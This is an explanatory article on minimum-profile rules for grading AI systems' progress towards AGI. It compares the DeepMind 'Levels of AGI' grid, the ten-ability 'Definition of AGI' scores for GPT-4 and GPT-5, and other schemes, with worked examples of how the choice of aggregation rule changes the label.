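# Minimum-profile criteria for classifying AI systems as narrow AI, emergent AGI, full AGI or super-AGI

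## What a minimum-profile rule is, and the four stages it is meant to separate

A minimum-profile rule classifies an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its progress towards general intelligence. Evaluators test the system on a list of abilities and grant a stage label only if it reaches a set level on every one, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for poor memory. The rule is one answer to an old dispute over what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it matters most for systems that are very good at some things and poor at others.

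### From three kinds of AI to four stages

Introductions to the subject usually divide AI into artificial narrow intelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow intelligence as performing a single function at human level or better, and AGI as able to learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines superintelligence as systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. A program that outdoes people at one task is still narrow if it can do nothing else. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists Go, chess, poker and drone racing as contests in which AI already outdoes people.

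The line between narrow AI and emergent AGI is disputed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* classes ChatGPT as narrow, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and reports that most experts would do the same. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) had already classed it as "Emerging AGI" in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Both works describe ChatGPT as uneven, but they disagree about whether broad, patchy competence counts as general.

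A four-stage scale can accommodate that case. Narrow AI performs well, perhaps better than any person, on one task or family of tasks. Emergent AGI has some competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks but is still below skilled adults on many of them. Full AGI matches capable humans on every ability on the list, and super-AGI exceeds the best humans, or groups of them, across virtually all abilities. "Emergent" here means "beginning to appear". Machine-learning researchers also use the word for capabilities that a developer did not anticipate, but a developer could fully plan an emergent AGI.

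No standard defines all four terms. The closest is *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines narrow AI as focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem, and AGI as addressing a broad range of tasks "with a satisfactory level of performance". It notes that people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can. The two entries contain no numbers or stages and do not define "satisfactory".

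Morris and colleagues grade systems on a grid of performance against breadth. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) has levels from AAI-0 to AAI-5, where AAI stands for autonomous AI. Aguirre sets out his labels in a chapter of his essay, *What are AGI and superintelligence?* The table gives the closest match to the four stages in each scheme.

| Stage | Morris and colleagues | Chojecki | Aguirre |
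|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Narrow AI, at any of five performance levels | No direct match (AAI-0, fixed automation, is nearest) | Narrow AI |
| Emergent AGI | Emerging AGI | AAI-3, "Baby AGI" | AGI [weak] |
| Full AGI | Competent AGI, with Expert and Exceptional AGI above it | AAI-4, "Full AGI" | AGI [full], with AGI [partial] below it |
| Super-AGI | Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | AAI-5, Superintelligence | Superintelligence |

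The matches are loose. Chojecki measures how far a system can run and improve itself without people, so his lower levels don't really measure how narrow a system is. He puts agents built on language models at AAI-1, two levels below "Baby AGI", but the language models of 2023 already qualified as "Emerging AGI" on the DeepMind grid.

The definitions in the full AGI row differ the most. Aguirre's weak AGI is general-purpose AI at the average human level, sometimes above it. His full AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and he notes that no human has this type of intelligence. A system at the median of skilled adults on most tasks is therefore far below Aguirre's full AGI, but it is a "Competent AGI" for Morris and colleagues, who think that level best matches many existing definitions of AGI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote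 the 2023 grid, defines the levels differently. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that his "minimal AGI" handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while his full AGI also covers exceptional feats such as creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

### The rule, and two looser ones

A profile is the list of a system's scores, one for each ability tested. Write $s_i$ for the score on ability $i$, and $t_{i,L}$ for the threshold on that ability for stage $L$. Under a minimum-profile rule the system is at stage $L$ if

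$$s_i \ge t_{i,L} \quad \text{for every ability } i \text{ on the list,}$$

and its label is the highest stage for which this holds. Statisticians would call the rule conjunctive, because the conditions are joined by "and". If the thresholds rise from each stage to the next, there is a quicker way to the same answer: find the stage that each score reaches on its own, then take the lowest. A system with super-AGI scores on nine abilities and an emergent-AGI score on the tenth is an emergent AGI.

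Unlike a minimum-profile rule, an average is compensatory, meaning that points gained on one ability can make up for points lost on another. Averages are an established way to measure intelligence in this field. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the Legg-Hutter score, which formally defines intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks.

Suppose two hypothetical systems are scored out of 100 on five abilities. System A scores 100 on four abilities and 10 on the fifth, for an average of 82. System B scores 70 on all five. Under a minimum-profile rule that requires at least 60 on each ability, B passes and A fails, despite A's higher average. A's four perfect scores can't make up for the 10, so its developers can only get it to pass by improving the fifth ability.

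The "pass most of the list" rule lies between the two. If four passes out of five are enough, A qualifies alongside B. Several well-known definitions use this rule. Morris and colleagues specify a minimum performance "over most tasks" but decline to name the share. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent and are still generally intelligent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes a level of generality for agents that can operate across the majority of human cognitive task domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, omits the word "most" when it describes Morris and colleagues' DeepMind levels as minimum performance thresholds across tasks. That sounds like the strict rule, under which A would not qualify. Counting passes also treats all failures alike, whether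 a system can't keep a beat or can't remember yesterday.

Some averages, such as the geometric mean, give extra weight to low scores but are still less strict than the minimum rule. The geometric mean of A's scores is about 63 and that of B's is 70, so B ranks higher, but A would still clear a pass mark of 60. Legg's test, as reported by The Decoder, is stricter than any fixed list. The system must pass all the typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

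When measurement is noisy, a minimum rule without error margins will fail some systems that meet every threshold, and it will fail more of them as the list of abilities grows. Suppose a system meets the threshold on ten abilities, and each test has a 95% chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, the system has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten tests. This is a practical concern because Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that the same system can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

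### Go programs and jagged profiles

The classic case for the rule is a program that plays Go. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates DeepMind's AlphaGo as superhuman at Go, but the program is not competent at anything else. (Morris and colleagues rate it one level lower, at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and reserve "superhuman" for its successor, AlphaZero.) Most people would agree that no further improvement at Go could make such a program an AGI.

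Whether an AI system passes a test based on its average score can depend on the scale. Suppose the test covers five abilities, and a program plays Go perfectly but can do nothing else. If scores are capped at 100, the program averages 20 and fails. If 100 is instead a typical person's score and there is no cap, the program might score 1,000 at Go and zero on the other four abilities. It would then average 200, twice the human figure. A minimum score for each ability would fail the program on both scales because of the four zeros.

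AlphaGo is easy to classify because it excels at one task and can do nothing else. General systems are harder to classify because their profiles are jagged, with very high and very low scores side by side. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of AI models in 2024 that could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this unevenness by scoring two of OpenAI's models on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Its total was 57, compared with 27 for the older GPT-4.

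Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to adding such scores up. A system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage gets nine points towards its total for speed, but he doubts that anything unable to retain new information from one session to the next is generally intelligent. I find his objection persuasive for deciding what to call a system, but the minimum score is a much worse measure of progress than the total. GPT-4 also scored zero on memory storage, so the minimum stayed at zero between the two models while the total doubled.

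A strict rule has two further effects on jagged systems. First, if emergent AGI requires even a modest score on every ability, a model with a single zero counts as narrow AI, alongside AlphaGo, however many subjects it can handle. Second, the rule delays the AGI label until a system's last ability passes, by which time its other abilities may be far past human level. *From AGI to ASI* expects the first AGI to be superhuman already on many tasks, because current models are superhuman in many respects and lack only generality. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes from the same unevenness that there is no clear finish line for AGI, and that policy should follow specific dangerous capabilities. A minimum rule provides a finish line, but AI might automate much of the economy before any system crosses it.

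### The weakest part in engineering

Engineers have used the same principle for decades. NASA grades a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). According to NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering handbook, a system is at level 2 if any one element is at level 2. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) applies the rule to AI by giving a system the lowest level among its models, data pipelines and other parts. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) extends it from components to conditions, so a project with impressive experiments but no clear legal right to its data gets a level no higher than the legal problem allows.

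NASA warns that a system built from mature parts may itself be immature if nobody has ever integrated them. A profile of separate abilities can likewise miss a failure to combine them, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues add problem solving and social cognition, two faculties that draw on several others at once. Vasquez and colleagues treat missing evidence about a condition as neutral, so only positive evidence of a defect lowers the level. That rule would be too lenient for a claim of full AGI, because a developer could pass by leaving out the tests its system would fail.

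The analogy is weakest on whether every part is needed. A spacecraft with one untested valve may not fly at all, but a model that cannot judge music can still write software. Vasquez and colleagues refer to the lowest readiness among a system's *essential* parts, so anyone who applies the principle to AGI has to argue that each ability on the list is essential. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

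### Four choices behind every scheme

Anyone who designs a scheme has to choose which abilities to measure, which people to compare the system with, how high to set the thresholds, and how to combine the scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities, and they leave out physical skills. Chojecki thinks models of human cognition are not enough, since people usually define AGI by results, and he includes tool use and economic output. The choice of abilities matters under a minimum rule because a system can fail on any ability that is added.

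The comparison group can matter as much as the list. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is measured against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most adults cannot program, so a system could beat the median of that sample at programming and still program poorly. *Keep the Future Human* raises the more basic difficulty that people differ too much at any given kind of cognitive work for there to be a single "human level" to match.

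Thresholds then turn a comparison into a pass mark, such as the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile. They can differ between abilities; Chojecki's "Full AGI" level requires 0.9 out of 1 for planning but 0.7 for coordination. A percentile means little until someone has chosen the tasks and tested the people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of the DeepMind levels, which set requirements for a future benchmark but include no runnable tests.

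How scores should be combined depends on the length of the list. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If systems had to pass every task, adding tasks could only cause them to lose their labels, so requiring "most" tasks makes more sense for this benchmark. A strict rule suits a short list of broad abilities better. Even then, strong results can offset some weak ones, because each broad score combines many separate tasks. The simplest method that Burnell and colleagues mention is to aggregate the results within each faculty, which would let a system pass on memory as a whole while failing badly at one kind of remembering.

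## The 2023 "Levels of AGI" grid: depth of performance against breadth of tasks

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" is the main example of a scheme that requires a system to pass most of the list but not all of it. Morris and colleagues started from nine accounts of AGI, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter. All nine emphasize breadth to some extent, but some set no standard of quality. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, for instance, argued in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGIs because they could discuss many topics and carry out many tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth is crucial, but objected that a model can write code and do mathematics and still be wrong too often to qualify as AGI.

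"Levels of AGI" grades a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The grade depends only on results, so the system doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious. Showing that it can do the tasks is enough, even if it is never released and replaces no workers. The system doesn't need physical skills, but in principle it does need metacognitive skills, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help.

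### Six levels and two columns

The narrow column covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Comparison with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
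| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Toxicity detectors; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; IBM's Watson; PaLI, which answers questions about images; the best language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo | None yet |
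| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero, Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

Morris and colleagues describe these placements as approximate. The general column shows where general systems stood in 2023. The paper originally called level 4 "Virtuoso", and some later papers still use that name.

AlphaGo reaches level 4 in the narrow column but has no place in the general one. Even level 1 there requires a system to match an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, and AlphaGo can't write a sentence. It doesn't fit the general cell at level 0 either, because that cell is for arrangements in which people do the work.

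Language models appear in both the narrow and general columns. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. A system with uneven abilities therefore gets one label overall and can get higher ones for its best tasks. Because a single label hides this unevenness, Morris and colleagues recommend that developers list the mix of levels in each model's documentation.

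A conspicuous weakness within a single task can keep a system from reaching a higher level. DALL-E 2 is at the Expert level because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but it doesn't reach level 4 because it gives hands the wrong number of fingers and produces illegible lettering. Ordinary users may get only Competent results from it, since writing a good prompt takes skill.

The grid's several levels can also accommodate rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging AGI. OpenAI's definition requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and they place it three levels higher, at Exceptional AGI.

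### Most tasks, or all of them

For the general column, the grid specifies "the minimum performance over most tasks needed to achieve a given rating". A Competent AGI must reach the median of skilled adults on "most cognitive tasks" and may do much better on some of them. For testing, Morris and colleagues first ask for "the majority" of a future benchmark and then for a very high share of it. They hesitate to specify an exact figure, giving 90% only as an example of what one might look like.

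In the notation used earlier, with $n$ tasks and a required share $q$, a system is a general AI at level $L$ if

$$\frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i \ge t_{i,L}}{n} \ge q.$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives the minimum-profile rule. Any lower value allows some complete failures.

Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks. System C does 40 of them at the 99th percentile of skilled adults and 52 at the median, but it can't do the last eight, which all require using something it learned on a previous day. If a system must reach a level on 90% of the tasks to be classified there, C is a Competent AGI, because it reaches at least the median on 92. If the required share is 95%, C isn't a general AI at any level, because its eight failures fall below even the Emerging threshold. System D does all 100 tasks about as well as an unskilled person, so it is an Emerging AGI whatever the required share. C therefore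 ranks above D at 90% and below it at 95%. If only a majority of tasks were required, a system could fail 49 of them completely and still qualify.

The result also depends on how the testers divide up the list, even when C's abilities stay the same. If they replace the eight memory tasks with 20 finer ones, C passes 92 out of 112, or 82%, and loses its label at the 90% threshold. If they merge the eight into two, C passes 92 out of 94, or 98%, and keeps the label even at a 95% threshold.

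Morris and colleagues defend some tolerance by arguing that, once a system has passed enough tests, any undiscovered failures will be too specialized or atypical to matter in practice. This is reasonable when the failures are rare and unrelated, but C's failures have a single cause that almost any job would expose within a week.

Morris and colleagues also give a stricter test. To show that a system is *not* an AGI at a given level, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Remembering yesterday's lesson is surely such a task, so by this test C isn't a Competent AGI, although it passes 92% of the benchmark. The two passages would be consistent if a system had to pass every task that people can typically do and the percentage applied only to the rest, but Morris and colleagues don't draw that distinction. They do ask whether some tasks, such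 as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory at certain levels. If learning new skills were compulsory for Competent AGI, C would fail at any value of $q$.

### No task list and a shifting comparison group

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. They decline to propose a benchmark because the work is complex and needs people from many organizations and disciplines. They say a benchmark should cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the ability to learn. They also want it to include open-ended and interactive tasks, which are closer to real work than most AI tests but harder to score. Without a benchmark, nobody can check the placements in the grid, including the 2023 one for chatbots. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a list of ten faculties that an evaluation should cover.

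Another problem is that the comparison group changes with the task, because the percentiles from level 2 upwards refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For recognizing faces, that group includes almost every adult, while for translating legal contracts it is a small group of specialists. A system at the 50th percentile on every task would therefore match a typical translator at translating and a typical radiologist at reading scans, a combination of skills that no single person has.

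It is also unclear how much skill someone needs to count as a skilled adult. For Go, the group could be everyone who knows the rules or only tournament players, and the same program could beat most of the first group and lose to nearly all of the second. The comparison group also changes between levels 1 and 2, from unskilled people to skilled ones. A translation program that is worse than four in five fluent speakers but far better than a beginner fits neither description well, though it presumably stays at level 1.

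Another open question is whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. Morris and colleagues think the answer may depend on the task. They point out that the useful comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Allowing AI tools in comparisons for office work would raise the human standard every time those tools improved, so a system could lose its level without getting any worse.

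### Breadth as a matter of degree

The grid has only two columns, so a system's breadth is either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* calls the grid a valuable starting point but argues that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasts of an agent's impact depend on how general it is. Above a null value, G.0, it has five degrees:

| Degree | What the agent can do | Systems rated there |
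|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive task domains | None of the four rated |
| G.5 | The entire suite of human cognitive tasks | None of the four rated |

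This scale has separate degrees for "most" and "all", while Morris and colleagues try to cover both with one column. It also separates AlphaGo from a self-driving car, which has to deal with routes, obstacles and traffic rules. But G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to just under half of them, and it doesn't distinguish ChatGPT-3.5 from a later model that can operate a browser. The scale has no percentiles, so "successfully" could mean at a beginner's level or an expert's.

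The criticism applies to the two columns more than to the definition behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a threshold, and that range can be wider or narrower. An evaluator could report the share of tasks at or above each level. For system C, that would be 92% at Competent or above, 40% at Exceptional or above and none at Superhuman. The evaluator would not have to choose $q$ first, and the results would still show C's eight failures.

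Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2*, keep the grid and insert a "Broad" column between Narrow and General. Its purpose is practical. They think a model that is mediocre at everything produces little of value, and they want developers to aim first for an expert-level strength on top of basic general ability. They call such a system a specialized generalist and give it three stages:

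- **Emerging:** it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one domain and is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of other tasks. In 2024 they thought language models for medicine, such as Med-Gemini, were close to this.
- **Competent:** it is competent at about 20% of the typical tasks of life and work, and its general abilities are at the median of skilled adults or better.
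- **Expert:** it handles about 90% of tasks at the 90th percentile, with general abilities between the 50th and 90th percentiles.

The first stage requires both a peak and a floor. AlphaGo meets only the first condition, and an ordinary chatbot of 2023 met only the second. A system that meets both would already count as an Emerging AGI on the original grid, because Morris and colleagues allow a general system to be much better at some tasks than at others. Despite its name, the new column therefore depends more on depth than on intermediate breadth. The 20% figure comes from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects. Zhang and colleagues infer that 20% of all skills would cover nearly 80% of typical situations, but they offer no measurement of this.

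### Autonomy on its own scale

Chojecki's levels rise as a system needs less human help. Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of the grid and give it a separate scale, which describes how a person and an AI system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability at which it becomes likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
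| 1, Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Reading a sign with a translation app | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarizing a set of documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3, Collaborator | The two work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
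| 5, Agent | The AI acts alone | Autonomous personal assistants, which did not yet exist in 2023 | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. A teacher may want pupils to work at level 0 however good the software is.

A narrow system must reach Expert level before it is likely to work well as a consultant, but a general system only needs to reach Emerging (level 1). Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to general systems' uneven performance: one at level 1 overall may be at level 2 or 3 on the tasks people consult it about. Its performance on the intended task can therefore matter more than its overall level when deciding whether to deploy it.

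The ratings by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel support keeping autonomy separate from generality. On their own autonomy scale, which runs from A.0 to A.5, they rate AlphaGo A.3 because it chooses and plays its moves without oversight. ChatGPT-3.5 is much more general but is rated only A.2. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy of the four systems, A.4, and the second-lowest generality.

### Later placements, and Legg's "minimal" and "full" AGI

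The chatbots that Morris and colleagues rated as Emerging AGI are now several generations old. They later renamed level 4, citing a 2025 paper, but kept the original placements. Zhang and colleagues still rated language models as Emerging AGI in 2024, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel read the grid as giving the same rating to systems from around that year.

Shane Legg described his own stages in a December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He defined minimal AGI as a system that can do what people can typically do. A lower threshold would include systems that fail at things ordinary people can do, and a much higher one would exclude many people. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition. Superintelligence is somewhere beyond that, though he says every definition of it he has tried has had significant problems.

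Morris and colleagues, including Legg, had matched Legg's older definition of AGI, which is almost the same as "minimal AGI", to their Competent level. The match is loose because Legg's thresholds are lower and his rule for combining them is stricter. A minimal AGI needs only typical human performance, so it may program poorly if most people do. But a system doesn't qualify if it fails any one task in a set of perhaps thousands, or if testers find any failure in the months-long search that follows, during which they may look inside the system. C would be a Competent AGI if the required share of tasks were 90%, but it wouldn't be a minimal AGI, because it can't remember what it learned yesterday and people typically can. A system that could do everything a typical person can, but no skilled work, would be a minimal AGI and probably only an Emerging AGI on the grid.

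Legg said in the interview that existing systems showed "a lot more than sparks" of AGI, but he did not think they had reached even the minimal stage. He said they could use about 150 languages and had phenomenal general knowledge, but were poor at learning new skills over an extended period, which he considers essential for anyone starting a job. They also had trouble judging which of two cars in a picture was really bigger when one was further away, and counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram. He guessed that minimal AGI was about two years off, and The Decoder reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after that.

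An institutional definition of AGI has since adopted Legg's strictness about failures. In April 2025 Google (2025) still described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". By September 2026 Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika were directors of the new DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, their launch essay reserves the term AGI for a system with *every* cognitive ability that the human brain has. The directors acknowledge that current systems still fail at some basic tasks and predict that those gaps will close soon. The institute says its essays are not Google's official view, so company policy may not have changed.

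Constantin reports that Legg told the Financial Times the same month that it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived. That doesn't determine where the systems of 2026 belong on the 2023 grid. A few basic failures rule out AGI under the institute's definition, but a system with them could still be a Competent AGI on the grid if it reached the median of skilled adults on most tasks.

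## The 2025 "Definition of AGI": ten human abilities and a score out of 100

The 2023 grid sets levels of performance but doesn't list tasks for testing them. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues took a list of ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence and assigned points to each. They count a system as an AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile (broad in skill) and proficient (deep in skill) as a well-educated adult's. A system's "AGI Score" runs from 0% to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI. The scheme has no label for emergent AGI below that score.

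The list comes from CHC theory, which rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which tests the same people tend to do well on. Such a pattern suggests that the tests draw on a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, above broad abilities such as working memory and narrow ones such as memory span. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed it, is among the definition's 33 authors.

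Hendrycks and colleagues changed the list to suit software. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory domains. They also merged some of the others, so that "speed" covers both processing speed and reaction time. An AI doesn't need a body to pass, and it can use a virtual mouse instead of a real one.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

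The scheme gives each broad ability ten points and divides them among narrower abilities. The last two columns show the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | What it covers, with the points available | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words (1), reading comprehension (3), writing (3), English usage (3) | 6 | 10 |
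| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction (2), induction (4), understanding what others believe (2), planning (1), adapting to a changed rule (1) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text (2), sounds (2), images and video (4), and combinations of them (2) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Linking items such as a face and a name (4), remembering the gist of events and stories (3), remembering things exactly (3) | 0 | 0 |
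| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and words quickly (6), not making up facts (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception (4), generating images and video (3), visual reasoning (2), scanning a complex scene (1) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition (4), a natural voice (3), speech sounds (1), rhythm (1), musical judgment (1) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten timed tasks, such as reading, copying text and reacting to a signal (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
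| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The rule for earning points varies by narrow ability. For induction (working out a hidden rule from examples), the test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles that each show a grid of figures with one missing. The system takes the test once in pictures and once in words. On each version, it earns no points for scoring below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th to the 90th, and two from the 90th upwards.

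Full marks in science require proficiency in only two of three subjects. A system earns one point if it is proficient in physics, chemistry or biology, and two if it is proficient in any two of them. The usual proof is the top mark on an Advanced Placement exam (a college-level exam for American high-school students). The third subject adds nothing, so a system could score 100% overall without knowing any chemistry. Visual reasoning is scored more strictly. A system earns two points if it passes tests of mental rotation, chart reading, clock reading and several other skills, and none if it fails any of them.

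Each ability is worth at most ten points, which limits how much a model's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. A model that knows far more facts than any person, for example, gets no extra credit for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and sometimes name a benchmark, and they expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. Having no fixed test makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, and they advise graders to rephrase questions as a further check. But it also means that two careful graders could give the same model different scores. The published total has also varied slightly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which re-scores the same profiles with a different method, gives 58% for GPT-5.

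### Where the points came from

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. The scores for long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change.

The ten abilities overlap, so one weakness can lower the score in several of them. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott examined GPT-5's lost points in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They report that leading models did 15 to 40 points better on visual reasoning puzzles when given a verbal description instead of the image, and conclude that the models' remaining difficulty is probably in perceiving the puzzles. GPT-5 therefore seems to lose points for weak visual perception under reasoning and working memory as well as under visual processing. A system that couldn't see at all would lose ten points for visual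 processing, four for visual working memory and at least two for induction, so it could not score above 84.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On SPACE, a spatial reasoning benchmark, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% on a subset of the questions in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. They thought only long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024.

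Both profiles are now out of date. The models of late 2026 are several generations newer than GPT-5, but Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores in November. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning, which suggests that a new profile would show more points for induction. It also reports that the model was more likely than its rivals to give wrong answers confidently, which suggests continued trouble with memory retrieval. A system gets the four points for accuracy in that area only if it makes up fewer than 5% of its answers on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and GPT-5 made up more than 30%.

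In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 running in an agentic harness (software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task) would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory. He doubted it would reach 100% on every ability.

### An average for progress and a minimum for the label

The AGI Score is a sum of points, which with equal weights is the same as an average. If $p_i$ is the number of points for ability $i$, then

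$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i, \qquad 0 \le p_i \le 10.$$

The total score is a compensatory measure of progress, since a model that gains three points for speech and loses three for reasoning keeps the same score. But a model can reach 100 only with full marks in all ten abilities, so the label "AGI" follows a conjunctive, minimum-profile rule.

A lower cut-off hides the difference. If the cut-off is $c$ points, where $c$ is at least 90, a system can pass with only $c - 90$ points on its weakest ability. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system with full marks for nine abilities and six points for long-term memory storage would meet his threshold with 96%, but it would not be an AGI under the definition he helped to write.

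Hendrycks and colleagues give a starker example, a hypothetical system that scores 90%, with full marks for nine abilities and nothing for long-term memory storage. It would read, reason, see and hear as well as the scheme can measure, but it would fail every test of long-term memory storage because it would lose whatever it learned in one session by the next. Graders might introduce several fictional people and ask two days later which one was the botanist. They might ask the system to use the Oxford comma in all future writing and check a week later whether it still did so without a reminder. They might also teach it a procedure for cleaning up a type of spreadsheet and later ask for that procedure by name.

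Judged by its total, this system is 90% of the way to AGI and ranks above a system with eight points on every ability, which would score 80% and could remember most of what people told it. The second system might well be more useful for a job that lasts longer than a day. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the 90% system would suffer from a form of "amnesia" that severely limits what it can do, and that the total could mislead people. They say developers should report the whole profile alongside the total.

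The 2025 "Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, and Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. An engine without a fuel pump loses far more than a tenth of its power. If the analogy is right, the lowest score should count for much more than a tenth of the total, at least when the ability is as basic as memory.

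### Capability contortions

Developers can work around a system's missing abilities by using its strengths in one area to compensate for profound weaknesses in another, which makes the system appear more general than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". The compensation happens inside the system, before anyone adds up the scores.

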